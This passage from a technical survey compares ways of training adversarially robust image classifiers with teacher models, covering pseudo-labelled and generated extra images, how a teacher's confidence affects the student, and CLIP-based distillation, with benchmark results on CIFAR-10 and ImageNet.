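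Wang and colleagues also tried matching CLIP's features, which gave at best 52.98% clean accuracy and 24.53% robust accuracy, the latter lower than TeCoA's. In ARREST, by contrast, features were the best target. The most likely reason is that PMG-AFT gives its teacher attacked images, which distort the teacher's features, while ARREST gives its teacher clean ones.

Running the original CLIP on every new attacked image also takes more compute. An epoch took 849 seconds with PMG-AFT and 551 with TeCoA.

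Wang and colleagues' robustness figures are probably too high. The original CLIP kept 42.18% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their ten-step PGD attack at 1/255, but only 0.77% in Xing and colleagues' tests with the same architecture, budget and number of steps. When Wang and colleagues tested with AutoAttack, PMG-AFT's average fell to 17.91% and TeCoA's to 10.33%.

The independent comparison by Xing and colleagues is more reliable. They trained both methods on ImageNet at 1/255 and tested them on 14 other datasets. PMG-AFT reached 54.25% clean accuracy and 33.89% under AutoAttack, and TeCoA 51.35% and 32.17%. The advantage is much smaller than in the original paper, and it disappeared at a test budget of 4/255, where both scored below 3%. (FARE had the best clean accuracy of the existing methods, at 59.45%, but only 20.97% under AutoAttack.)

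Xing and colleagues' own method, AdvFLYP, shows that better training data can help as much as guidance from the original model. It replaces ImageNet's labelled photographs with a million captioned images from the web, and trains the student to match each attacked image with its caption, as CLIP did with clean images in pretraining. Without a teacher, it reached 54.27% clean accuracy and 34.94% under AutoAttack, slightly better than PMG-AFT. Adding PMG-AFT's second and third terms raised robust accuracy to 37.40% but lowered clean accuracy to 53.86%. Instead matching the student's features for the attacked image to the original CLIP's features for that image, and to the student's own features for the clean image, raised clean accuracy to 57.50% but barely changed robustness. With both additions, the student reached 55.84% clean accuracy and 37.74% robust accuracy.

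## Labelling extra training images with a non-robust classifier

AdvFLYP trained on a million extra images that already had captions. Most images have neither captions nor labels, but a non-robust classifier can act as the teacher and label them, because it only has to classify images that haven't been attacked. The student then trains adversarially on the labelled images without using the teacher again.

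### Robust self-training

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, call this method robust self-training. On CIFAR-10, it had three steps:

1. They trained an ordinary WRN-28-10 on the 50,000 labelled training images. Its clean accuracy was 96.0%.
2. They ran this network on 500,000 unlabelled images and recorded the most probable class for each, known as a pseudo-label.
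3. They trained a new WRN-28-10 with TRADES on both sets, taking half of each batch from each set.

The pseudo-label replaces the true label in the clean term of TRADES. The teacher's labels therefore enter the loss in the same place as in Low Temperature Distillation, but they are hard labels for new images instead of soft labels for the original training images.

The new images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of web search results from which CIFAR-10's creators had picked and labelled their images by hand. Most images in the collection show none of CIFAR-10's ten classes. Carmon and colleagues therefore trained a separate classifier with an eleventh class for everything else, and kept the 50,000 images it most confidently assigned to each of the ten classes. They also removed near-duplicates of the test images. Many of the images labelled as frogs or deer showed neither animal.

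The student reached 89.7% clean accuracy and 62.5% under a tuned PGD attack. The published TRADES model scored 84.9% and 55.4%, and a TRADES model with the student's architecture scored 84.5% and 54.1%. Ordinary training on the same enlarged dataset gave 96.4% clean accuracy and no robustness, so the student's robustness depended on adversarial training.

With 100,000 extra images, the gain was about half as large. Replacing half of the 500,000 images with random ones from the collection still left a noticeable gain, but using only random images left almost none.

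A simple model shows why imperfect labels can be enough. Suppose there are two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and each image is $x_i=y_i\mu+\xi_i$, where $\mu$ is a fixed vector and $\xi_i$ is random noise. A linear classifier predicts the sign of $\hat\theta^{\top}x$, where $\hat\theta$ averages the images multiplied by their pseudo-labels $\hat y_i$:

$$\hat\theta=\frac1n\sum_i \hat y_i x_i=\Big(\frac1n\sum_i\hat y_i y_i\Big)\mu+\frac1n\sum_i\hat y_i\xi_i$$

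If the labeller is right two times out of three, the factor in front of $\mu$ is 1/3 instead of 1. This shortens the vector but doesn't change its direction, and the classifier uses only the direction. With enough images in a high-dimensional space, the noise term becomes relatively small. Carmon and colleagues prove that a robust classifier in this model needs many more images than a merely accurate one, but the additional images don't need true labels.

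### Tests with wrong labels

In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) independently developed almost the same method. They compared fixed pseudo-labels from an ordinary classifier with the student's own changing output on the clean image, and found that using both worked best.

To measure the effect of label errors, they trained the labeller on between 500 and 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, which gave it error rates from 48% down to 7%. The student trained on 4,000 correctly labelled images and 16,000 with pseudo-labels. Its robust accuracy hardly changed as the labeller's error rate rose from 7% to 23%. Even at 48%, the student's robust accuracy was 6.3 points higher than that of the best model trained without the unlabelled images. Random label errors did slightly less harm than the labeller's mistakes.

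Ordinary training was much more sensitive to labeller error, with the student's clean accuracy falling by about 0.78 points for every point of error. Uesato and colleagues explain the difference by noting that most of the errors adversarially trained models make under attack are on images they classify correctly without one. A picture of a cat labelled "dog" is a bad example of a cat, but it can still teach the student to give the same answer for every slightly altered version of the picture.

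Carmon and colleagues obtained a similar result by training the labeller on fewer labelled images. With 8,000 labels, the student was about as robust as the TRADES model trained on all 50,000, and with 2,000 it was only about two points less robust. (The classifier that selected the extra images had still used all the labels.)

The choice of images caused more problems. Uesato and colleagues took their extra images from the same web collection, selecting them by search keywords and by the confidence of an ordinary ten-class classifier. With 200,000 extra images, a WRN-34 was 0.8 points more robust than TRADES under MultiTargeted, a strong version of PGD. With 500,000, it was 3.6 points less robust than TRADES, and its clean accuracy fell to 78.34%. They attribute the drop to the larger number of images outside CIFAR-10's classes. Carmon and colleagues' eleventh class may explain why their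 500,000 images helped, although the two groups' training settings also differed.

The gain from 200,000 images looked like 5.1 points under a weaker 20-step attack, but was 0.8 under a stronger one. Carmon and colleagues' seven-point gain under PGD may also be too high. Later results with AutoAttack are better evidence that extra images make a large difference.

### Reducing the cost in clean accuracy

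Robust self-training also raised clean accuracy, which adversarial training usually lowers. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) explains both effects with linear regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. The true value for an input $x$ is exactly $x^{\top}\theta^*$, with no noise. The model has more parameters than training examples, so many parameter vectors $\theta$ fit the data perfectly, and training picks the shortest one.

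Adding a correctly labelled example can make this model worse. Suppose $\theta^*=(1,0,1)$ and the only training input is $(0,0,1)$. The solution with the smallest norm is $(0,0,1)$, which is wrong only in the first coordinate. Adding the input $(1,1,0)$ with its correct label, 1, changes the solution to $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,1)$. The error in the first coordinate falls from 1 to $\tfrac12$, but the second coordinate now also has an error of $\tfrac12$. If test inputs are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variances of 1 and 9 in those coordinates, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.5. Adversarial training also adds examples with correct labels, and it can raise the clean error in the same way.

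Robust self-training avoids this by using unlabelled inputs to keep the student close to the ordinary model. Let $\theta_{\text{std}}$ be the ordinary model, and let $A$ be the set of all models that fit the labelled examples and never change their prediction under an allowed perturbation. The student is

$$\theta_{\text{rst}}=\arg\min_{\theta\in A}\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\big(x^{\top}\theta-x^{\top}\theta_{\text{std}}\big)^2\Big]$$

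The conditions that define $A$ are linear and the true model $\theta^*$ satisfies them all. The student is therefore the projection of the ordinary model onto a flat set that contains the truth. With $E(\theta)$ for the average squared error on clean inputs, Pythagoras' theorem gives

$$E(\theta_{\text{std}})=E(\theta_{\text{rst}})+\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\big(x^{\top}\theta_{\text{std}}-x^{\top}\theta_{\text{rst}}\big)^2\Big]$$

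The last term can't be negative, so the student's clean error is never higher than its teacher's. The student's robust error equals its clean error, because no allowed perturbation changes its prediction. A more accurate teacher therefore gives a better guarantee, even if that teacher is easy to attack.

The proof assumes that the true function is linear and noiseless and that perturbations never change the true value. It also assumes unlimited unlabelled inputs from the test distribution and a student that satisfies every condition exactly. The theorem also requires the teacher to fit its labelled examples perfectly, although the projection argument works without this.

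Neural networks meet these assumptions only loosely. Raghunathan and colleagues tested the method on WRN-28-10 networks, using the 500,000 images from Carmon and colleagues. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | No extra images | With pseudo-labelled images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% / 0.8% | 96.4% / 0.3% |
| Plain adversarial training | 87.3% / 45.8% | 91.8% / 58.5% |
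| TRADES | 84.0% / 55.4% | 89.7% / 63.1% |

At this budget, the extra images roughly halved the loss of clean accuracy compared with ordinary training on the labelled images. The loss fell from 7.9 points to 3.4 for plain adversarial training and from 11.2 points to 5.5 for TRADES. At a smaller budget, the robust students were more accurate than ordinary models at every training set size tested. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) had earlier found that robust self-training improved both clean and robust error in a simulated curve-fitting problem.

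### Generated images

The owners of 80 Million Tiny Images have since withdrawn it because it contained offensive pictures. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues replaced it with images from a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021). They trained both the diffusion model and the ordinary classifier that labelled its images only on CIFAR-10's training images. The classifier had 95.68% clean accuracy. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) had used the same kind of labeller.

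A million generated images raised a WRN-28-10's robust accuracy from 54.44% to 60.73% under AutoAttack combined with MultiTargeted. The larger WRN-70-16 rose from 57.14% to 63.58%, and reached 66.10% with 100 million images and longer training. The 66.10% result surpassed every RobustBench entry at the time, including models trained on outside images. Even very blurry images, drawn from a simple statistical fit to each class, added 0.93 points to the WRN-28-10's robust accuracy.

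Gowal and colleagues also work out when such training would be as good as training on real, correctly labelled images. Two of the conditions are that the labeller is accurate on realistic images and that the generator doesn't produce adversarial examples that the labeller would mislabel. They think the generator is unlikely to produce such examples, since even strong attacks without access to gradients need thousands of queries to find one. The labeller's lack of robustness therefore does little harm here.

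In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) no longer needed a classifier to label the images, because their diffusion model generates each image for a requested class, which becomes its label. For sets of one million images, they still used a non-robust WRN-28-10 to select the best fifth of five million candidates. For larger CIFAR-10 sets, they kept every image and did not use the classifier. With 50 million images, a WRN-70-16 reached 93.25% clean accuracy and 70.69% under AutoAttack.

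| Method | Extra images for CIFAR-10 | Source of labels | Labeller accuracy varied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 500,000 from the web | Ordinary classifier, 96.0% accurate | Yes, through the number of labels |
| Uesato and colleagues | Up to 500,000 from the web | Ordinary classifier | Yes, from about 52% to 93% |
| Gowal and colleagues | Up to 100 million generated | Ordinary classifier, 95.68% accurate | Yes, down to 74.47% |
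| Wang and colleagues | Up to 50 million generated | Class requested from the generator | No labelling classifier |

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) examines how robustness depends on the student's size and on the number and quality of generated images. Its best CIFAR-10 model reached about 74% under AutoAttack, and other researchers now use such models as robust teachers. *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (2025) again uses a labeller trained on the labelled images, and aims to make the method more efficient by using fewer extra images.

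### More images or better labels

Several of these experiments used the same extra images but varied the quality of their labels, which helps to separate the effect of the labels from that of the images. The table below shows robust accuracy. Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because the attacks and budgets differ between experiments.

| Experiment | No extra images | Extra images, worse labels | Extra images, better labels |
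|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues, SVHN | 75.3% | 86.0% (pseudo-labels) | 86.4% (true labels) |
| Uesato and colleagues, CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels | 32.5% | 54.1% (pseudo-labels) | 55.5% (true labels) |
| Uesato and colleagues, SVHN with 1,000 labels | 66.0% | 84.4% (pseudo-labels) | 86.2% (true labels) |
| Gowal and colleagues, WRN-28-10 | 54.44% | 58.15% (74.47% labeller) | 60.73% (95.68% labeller) |
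| Gowal and colleagues, WRN-70-16 | 57.14% | 59.83% (74.47% labeller) | 63.58% (95.68% labeller) |

In the first three rows, pseudo-labels gave between 91% and 96% of the gain from true labels. Uesato and colleagues report about 98% for their own results, but this seems to be the ratio of the final accuracies, not of the gains. Carmon and colleagues' SVHN labeller got only 1.6% of the extra images wrong, so there was little room for true labels to do better.

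Better labels mattered more in Gowal and colleagues' experiment. Using the less accurate labeller lowered the smaller student's result by 2.6 points and the larger student's by 3.8, which was more than half of the larger student's gain. This suggests that a large pretrained model could be a useful labeller when a classifier trained on the available labels is inaccurate. On CIFAR-10, a labeller that is already 96% accurate leaves little room for improvement.

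The extra images were much less useful without pseudo-labels. Carmon and colleagues trained a student that used the 500,000 unlabelled images only in the adversarial term of TRADES. It reached 83.2% clean and 56.5% robust accuracy, only 1.1 points more robust than TRADES without the images. Pseudo-labels raised these figures to 89.7% and 62.5%. This weakens Uesato and colleagues' explanation that extra images help mainly by making predictions more stable. Training also seems to require fixed targets that are usually right.

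Even with good labels, the number and quality of the images matter. In Wang and colleagues' tests with a fixed training time, a WRN-28-10's robust accuracy rose from 54.37% with no generated images to 63.35% with one million, but only to 64.53% with 50 million. Robust overfitting disappeared at around 500,000 images. When the one million images were very poor, because the generator ran for only five steps, robust accuracy fell to 57.78%. Requesting a class from the generator, instead of labelling its images afterwards, raised robust accuracy by 0.9 points and clean accuracy by 1.4, but it also improved the images slightly.

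It is still unclear whether soft labels would work better than hard ones on extra images. The closest test is Wang and colleagues' use of label smoothing, which raised robust accuracy from 62.83% to 63.35% and clean accuracy from 90.40% to 91.12%. Stronger smoothing removed most of the robustness gain. But label smoothing uses no teacher, so the test doesn't show whether a teacher's soft labels would help more.

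## When a larger or more accurate teacher helps or hurts

In Gowal and colleagues' experiment, using a more accurate model to label new images made the student more robust. But when students learn from a teacher's outputs on the usual training images, some of the strongest teachers available leave them less robust than TRADES does without a teacher.

### Four properties of a teacher

A "stronger" teacher may have more parameters, higher clean accuracy, higher robust accuracy or more confidence on the student's training images. These properties often rise together, but they may affect the student differently. When a method runs the teacher only on clean images, the teacher's size and accuracy can affect the student only through the teacher's outputs on those images. Of the four properties, confidence describes those outputs most directly.

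Few experiments change one property of the teacher and hold the others fixed. *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* (Maroto, Ortiz-Jiménez and Frossard, 2022) kept the size fixed by using a ResNet-18 as both teacher and student. Lee and Chung compared 15 very different teachers, then changed the confidence of one of them.

| Experiment | Size | Clean accuracy | Confidence | Robustness |
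|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldblum and colleagues, two ordinary teachers | Varied | Uncontrolled | Uncontrolled | Near zero |
| Gowal and colleagues, two labellers | Uncontrolled | Varied | Irrelevant (hard labels) | Not robust |
| Chen and Lee, teacher temperatures | Fixed | Fixed | Varied | Near zero |
| Maroto and colleagues, ordinary and robust teachers | Fixed | Uncontrolled | Uncontrolled | Varied |
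| Lee and Chung, 15 robust teachers | Varied | Varied | Varied | Varied |
| Lee and Chung, true labels mixed into one teacher's output | Fixed | Fixed | Varied | Fixed |

### Robust teachers with weak students

Lee and Chung used 15 teachers, all adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. The student was always a ResNet-18, and the main analysis used RSLAD, which runs the teacher only on clean images. The table shows the four teachers they studied most closely. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack at 8/255, and "overfitting" is how far accuracy under 20-step PGD falls from its peak by the end of training.

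| Teacher | Parameters | Teacher clean / robust | Student robust | Overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 46 million | 85.21% / 56.94% | 52.21% | 0.15 points |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 88.54% / 64.20% | 50.94% | 0.20 points |
| WRN-28-10 | 36 million | 87.50% / 63.38% | 41.08% | 7.01 points |
| WRN-94-16 | 366 million | 93.68% / 73.71% | 44.07% | 5.44 points |

The least robust of these teachers produced the most robust student. That teacher came from Low Temperature Distillation, so it had itself learned from a non-robust network's soft labels. The most robust teacher produced a student 8.1 points weaker, and below the 46.46% that TRADES reached without a teacher. (The table gives single runs, which is why the scores for the last two teachers' students differ slightly from the averages given earlier.)

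The 2021 paper that introduced RSLAD reported that a student's robustness rises with the teacher's strength up to a point and then declines. The paper called this effect robust saturation and attributed it to a capacity gap, meaning that a small student can't reproduce what a much larger teacher computes.

Size alone does not explain Lee and Chung's results. Four of the teachers were WRN-28-10 networks with the same number of parameters, yet their students' robust accuracy ranged from 41.08% to 49.56%. The two smallest teachers, about the size of the student, produced students with only 45.33% and 46.61%. In the published figures for all 15 teachers, the student's robust accuracy correlates only weakly with the teacher's parameter count (0.11), clean accuracy (−0.05) and robust accuracy (−0.22), so none of the three would help much in choosing a teacher.

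### Confidence and adversarial variance

The two unsuccessful teachers were more confident than the two successful ones. When Lee and Chung ran the teachers on training images altered to fool the student, the unsuccessful ones still assigned nearly all their probability to one class, usually the right one. The successful teachers were also usually right, but spread their probability more widely.

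Lee and Chung link this to overfitting through adversarial variance, which measures how much a student's predictions under attack depend on which images it was trained on. They train one student on each half of the training set and attack both. If $\hat p$ is a student's output under attack and $\bar p$ is the normalised geometric mean of the two students' outputs, the variance is the average of $\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,\hat p)$. For example, if there are only two classes and one student gives "cat" 90% while the other gives it 50%, the normalised geometric mean is 75% and the variance is 0.11. The variance was 0.006 and 0.027 for the successful teachers, and 0.083 and 0.306 for the others.

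To test whether confidence causes the variance, they took the successful WRN-70-16 and mixed the true label into its output:

$$t_\alpha(x)=(1-\alpha)\,q(x)+\alpha\,y$$

As $\alpha$ rose, the targets became sharper, and both adversarial variance and overfitting increased. This is the best evidence for their explanation, because the teacher stayed the same. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of confidence, since a larger $\alpha$ also dilutes the teacher's information about similar classes, and losing that information could also harm the student.

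Their other indicator is the share of transferable examples. Let $\delta_S$ be the perturbation that attacks the student and $\delta_T$ the one that attacks the teacher. An example is transferable if

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,q(x)\big)\;\ge\;\mathrm{KL}\big(q(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,q(x+\delta_T)\big)$$

An attack on the student can move the teacher's output closer to where the teacher's own worst attack would put it than to its clean output. This happened in 98% and 68% of cases for the successful teachers and in 15% and 20% for the others. Across all 15 teachers, the share of such cases has a correlation of 0.90 with the student's robust accuracy.

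Lee and Chung call the lack of transferable examples a central cause of failure, but under RSLAD it can't be a direct cause, because the teacher never receives attacked images. The share of transferable examples must reflect something in the teacher's clean outputs, most plausibly how soft they are. It also depends partly on the student, because a different training method raised it from 20% to 33% with the same teacher.

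That method, Lee and Chung's Sample-wise Adaptive Adversarial Distillation (SAAD), is their remedy. It builds on AdaAD, which does run the teacher on attacked images, and weights each image's loss by the entropy of the teacher's output on the attacked version. Images on which the teacher is very confident therefore count for little. With the 63.38% teacher, the student reached 50.35% robust accuracy under SAAD, compared with 44.76% under the best earlier method. More than half of the gain came from averaging the student's weights late in training, which alone raised the earlier method to 48.18%.

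Choosing a better teacher was more effective. With the 56.94% teacher, the same earlier method reached 53.45% without SAAD or weight averaging.

SAAD would be risky with a non-robust teacher, because the teacher's uncertain outputs on attacked images may be unreliable. Lee and Chung found that their teachers were right more than 94% of the time even on the fifth of attacked training images where the teachers' outputs had the highest entropy.

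### Images the student can't learn

Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, offer a theory of why confident teachers cause overfitting. It starts from the observation that a given architecture misclassifies some training images under attack however it is trained. They trained 60 networks of each architecture, ten with each of two kinds of adversarial training and ten with distillation from each of four robust teachers, varying the random seed. They then attacked every training image, using the version of each network with the highest robust test accuracy. They call an image "unlearnable" for an architecture if all 60 networks misclassified it under attack.

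| Student architecture | Unlearnable images out of 50,000 |
|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 8,979 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1,697 |
| WRN-34-10 | 1,559 |

A further experiment suggests that networks memorise these images. Lee and Chung shuffled the labels of the unlearnable images and trained a ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training. The network eventually fitted nearly all the shuffled labels, and its robust test accuracy rose and fell as it did with the correct ones. Shuffling the same number of labels among the learnable images seriously harmed robust test accuracy.

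The theory studies a simplified problem with two classes. Each image consists of several patches, one of which carries the signal while the rest contain random noise. The signal lies along a direction $u$ in learnable images and along another direction $v$ in unlearnable ones. The student is a two-layer network whose weights are always perpendicular to $v$, so it can't detect the signal in unlearnable images. The theory compares two teachers that are both robust and confident on learnable images. The "good" teacher is undecided on unlearnable images, while the "bad" one is confident and correct on them because it can use $v$.

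The student's gradient shows why the good teacher's uncertainty helps. Let $z$ be the student's margin on the attacked image, positive when it is right, and let $z_T$ be the teacher's margin on the clean image. With $\sigma(a)=1/(1+e^{-a})$, the derivative of the distillation loss with respect to $z$ is

$$\sigma(z)-\sigma(z_T)$$

On an unlearnable image, the student starts with $z$ close to 0, so $\sigma(z)$ is about 0.5. The good teacher's target is also 0.5, so the gradient is nearly zero. The bad teacher's target is close to 1, so the gradient is about −0.5, almost the same as the true label would give. With the bad teacher, training keeps pushing the margin up, and the student can only raise it by memorising the noise in that image. An attacker can then add the memorised pattern to new images and overwhelm the signal that the student did learn.

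Lee and Chung prove that, with high probability, the student learns $u$ from either teacher. The student's robust error on new learnable images tends to zero with the good teacher, but is at least about one half, no better than guessing, with the bad one. Plain adversarial training behaves like training with the bad teacher if any images are unlearnable, and succeeds if none are.

The proof needs strong assumptions. The number of dimensions must grow at least as fast as the square of the number of examples, and training attacks may alter only the signal patch. There can be no more unlearnable images than roughly the logarithm of the dimension, which is a tiny fraction of the training set, whereas about 10% of CIFAR-10 was unlearnable for ResNet-18. The predicted difference still appeared in simulations with 200 examples in 100 dimensions, far outside the range the proof covers, and in CIFAR-10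 experiments that replaced up to 20% of the learnable images with unlearnable ones.

Capacity still matters in this account because a smaller student has more unlearnable images, and the teacher's confidence on those images determines how much harm they do. A teacher can be much larger than its student without causing overfitting if its predictions on those images remain uncertain.

The theory also suggests a way to choose a teacher. Lee and Chung use one adversarially trained network to find approximately unlearnable images, then measure each teacher's average entropy on attacked versions of them. Across 19 robust teachers, this entropy had a correlation above 0.9 with the student's robust accuracy. For four of the teachers, they also vary the perturbation budget, and the last three columns give the student's robust accuracy at each budget.

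| Teacher | Entropy on unlearnable images | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 (56.94% robust) | 1.906 | 80.18% | 72.03% | 55.47% |
| WRN-70-16 (64.20%) | 1.582 | 81.42% | 71.13% | 53.48% |
| WRN-94-16 (73.71%) | 0.872 | 79.89% | 66.70% | 44.39% |
| WRN-28-10 (63.38%) | 0.198 | 79.46% | 65.47% | 41.85% |

The choice of teacher made a difference of up to 13.6 points at a perturbation budget of 8/255, but little difference at 2/255, where only 38 training images were unlearnable. Much of the work on CLIP uses budgets between 1/255 and 4/255, so overconfident teachers may do less harm in that work.

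### From robust to ordinary teachers

Lee and Chung used only robust teachers, so applying their conclusions to CLIP or DINOv2 is an inference. That inference is fairly safe for the theory, because the distillation loss in the proof uses the teacher only on clean training images.

Ordinary teachers may be more likely to behave like the "bad" one. They can recognise an image by fragile patterns that a robust student must ignore, and these patterns may make them confident. This could also explain why, in Zhou and Pei's experiments, ordinary teachers helped a WRN-34-10 student but harmed a ResNet-18, for which over three times as many images are unlearnable.

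For ordinary teachers, it would make more sense to measure entropy on the clean versions of the images, because these teachers' outputs on attacked images are a poor guide to their clean outputs. Lee and Chung's results don't show how well that would work.

Maroto and colleagues did test ordinary teachers. Their method, Adversarial Knowledge Distillation (AKD), attacks the student and then minimises

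$$\mathrm{CE}\big(\alpha\,q(x')+(1-\alpha)\,y,\;p(x')\big)$$

The teacher receives the attacked image as input, which is a poor choice for a non-robust network, but the true label can correct some of the teacher's mistakes. The table shows results for ResNet-18 students under AutoAttack at 8/255. The ordinary teachers trained for 20 epochs, and $\alpha$ was 0.5. The four ordinary teachers in the group differed only in their random starting weights.

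| Teacher | CIFAR-10 clean / robust | CIFAR-100 clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain adversarial training) | 84.22% / 46.99% | 56.91% / 19.67% |
| One ordinary ResNet-18 | 86.28% / 44.63% | 61.90% / 21.23% |
| Four ordinary ResNet-18s | 86.91% / 45.64% | 63.11% / 21.98% |
| One adversarially trained ResNet-18 | 82.70% / 47.66% | 56.87% / 24.61% |

On CIFAR-10, the ordinary teachers improved clean accuracy but reduced robustness. On CIFAR-100, they improved both, though the baseline is rather weak. In Lee and Chung's tests, a TRADES student of the same architecture reached 22.32% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, about the same as the student trained with four ordinary teachers, but its clean accuracy was only 53.37%.

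On all four measures, averaging the outputs of four ordinary teachers worked better than using one teacher. An averaged output is usually more accurate than a single network's. It is also softer, because the networks disagree most on difficult images. Either the accuracy or the softness could explain the improvement.

Maroto and colleagues advise mixing in the true labels and stopping the teacher's training early. The right mixture depends on the teacher. A robust teacher worked best with $\alpha$ at about 0.75 or 0.8, but with an ordinary teacher on CIFAR-10, raising $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.6 reduced robust accuracy from 44.63% to 39.80%. Giving an ordinary teacher the clean image is safer. When Maroto and colleagues used an ordinary teacher with RSLAD, the student reached 85.47% clean and 46.11% robust accuracy without true labels.

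AKD mixes labels into the teacher's output, which seems to conflict with Lee and Chung's finding that mixing in labels increases overfitting. The difference is probably that AKD's teacher may be wrong on an attacked image, in which case the label pulls the target back towards the right class. If the teacher is already right, adding the label only makes the target sharper. This is the usual case for an ordinary teacher running on clean training images, which it nearly always classifies correctly.

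### Memorised training images

Researchers usually get a more accurate CIFAR-10 teacher by training a larger network on the same 50,000 images that the student will use. The larger network can fit those images almost perfectly, so it may assign 99.9% probability to the correct class on nearly all of them, including images for which it would have split the probability between classes if it hadn't trained on them.

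Its soft labels then have almost no effect. Replacing the true label with a soft label $t$ changes the entries of the cross-entropy gradient by a total of $2(1-t_y)$, where $t_y$ is the teacher's probability for the correct class:

| Teacher's probability for the correct class | Total change in the gradient |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.002 |
| 95% | 0.1 |
| 70% | 0.6 |

In the earlier three-class example, the absolute values of the entries in the true label's gradient summed to 1.4. A teacher that gives the correct class 99.9% probability would change that total by only about one part in 700, so the student would effectively be doing ordinary adversarial training. Raising the temperature can soften the targets, as in Chen and Lee's sweep, but it can't fully restore the difference between clear and ambiguous images if the teacher is equally sure of both.

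Several results fit this argument:

- Lee and Chung's most overconfident teacher produced RSLAD students that averaged 40.57% robust accuracy, while plain adversarial training with the same architecture reached 40.85%. The teacher was worth no more than the labels.
- Two of their teachers classified 98.7% and 99.4% of attacked training images correctly when the attack targeted the student. None of the 15 teachers scored above 93.7% even on clean test images, so these two must have fitted the training images much more closely than new ones.
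- In the 2026 work, Lee and Chung took two teachers from a single ResNet-18 training run. The version with the best robust test accuracy reduced the student's overfitting. The final version, which had overfitted, made it worse. Both teachers had the same size and architecture.
- In Goldblum and colleagues' appendix, the student of an ordinary WideResNet was about two points less robust than the student of a smaller ordinary ResNet-18.

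The Goldblum result directly compares non-robust teachers of different sizes, but it covers only two teachers and measures robustness under PGD. A proper test would keep the student, loss and training images the same, use non-robust teachers of several sizes, and measure the students under AutoAttack. It should also record each teacher's confidence on the training images, because a larger teacher that remained uncertain might do no harm.

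A teacher that hasn't trained on the student's images should be more useful, because its confidence on them is more like its confidence on new images. Consistent with this, TgRA's lead in robustness over plain adversarial fine-tuning was small on images its teacher had trained on and much larger on unseen images, though the experiments on unseen images also used fewer images. Gowal and colleagues also used their labeller on new images, and better accuracy clearly helped there.

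There are at least two ways to get such a teacher. One is to split the training set in half, train a teacher on each half, and have each teacher label the half it hasn't seen. The soft labels would reflect the teachers' uncertainty more accurately, but each teacher would have less data to learn from. Another is to use CLIP's zero-shot predictions, which involve no training on the student's labels. DINOv2 is somewhere in between, because the classifier on top of its features needs labels and could memorise some.

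Zero-shot predictions aren't necessarily soft. CLIP multiplies its cosine similarities by about 100 before the softmax, so similarities of 0.25 for "cat" and 0.20 for "dog" become logits that differ by 5. With only those two classes, "cat" would get a probability of 99.3%. CLIP also got about 40% of clean ImageNet images wrong in Jiang and colleagues' tests, so a student would probably need the true labels as well. Experiments would have to show whether zero-shot soft labels make a student more robust than ordinary labels do, since the memorisation argument removes only one reason to expect failure.

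### Sketches, paintings and unusual photographs

Large pretrained teachers have a much clearer benefit for another kind of robustness. A natural distribution shift is a change in the kind of image a model receives, such as from photographs to sketches, with no attacker involved. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Out-of-Distribution Robustness from Vision-Language Foundation Models*, used CLIP to teach smaller networks to cope with such shifts. Their method, Discrete Adversarial Distillation (DAD), prepares extra training images in advance:

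1. A one-step attack alters each ImageNet training image to raise CLIP's own classification loss.
2. A VQGAN, a generative network, encodes the altered image as a grid of entries from a fixed visual codebook and redraws it from them.
3. The method keeps the redrawn image only if CLIP still classifies it correctly.

If $\tilde x$ is the redrawn image, the student then minimises, apart from weights on the terms,

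$$\mathrm{CE}\big(y,p(x)\big)+D\big(q(x),p(x)\big)+D\big(q(\tilde x),p(\tilde x)\big)$$

The table gives results for a ViT-B/16 student. ImageNet-Rendition contains artworks and other renderings of objects, ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, and ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassifies.

| Training | ImageNet | Rendition | Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
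| No teacher | 79.9% | 39.5% | 29.2% | 19.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, clean images only | 78.6% | 51.5% | 34.7% | 16.0% |
| DAD with CLIP ResNet-101 | 81.2% | 48.7% | 34.5% | 24.3% |
| DAD with CLIP ViT-L/14 | 79.6% | 65.1% | 46.1% | 31.8% |

With DAD, the stronger CLIP teacher raised accuracy on all three shifted datasets, by up to 16 points, and lowered it slightly on ordinary ImageNet. Even without the extra images, CLIP's soft labels on clean photographs gave nearly half the total gain on renderings. CLIP was trained on a wide variety of web images, including many drawings and paintings, and its soft labels on photographs passed on some of that knowledge.

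The student also inherited CLIP's weaknesses. On ImageNet-C, which adds artificial noise, blur and other damage to photographs, DAD did worse than an earlier method that attacks the student during training and redraws the attacked images with a VQGAN.

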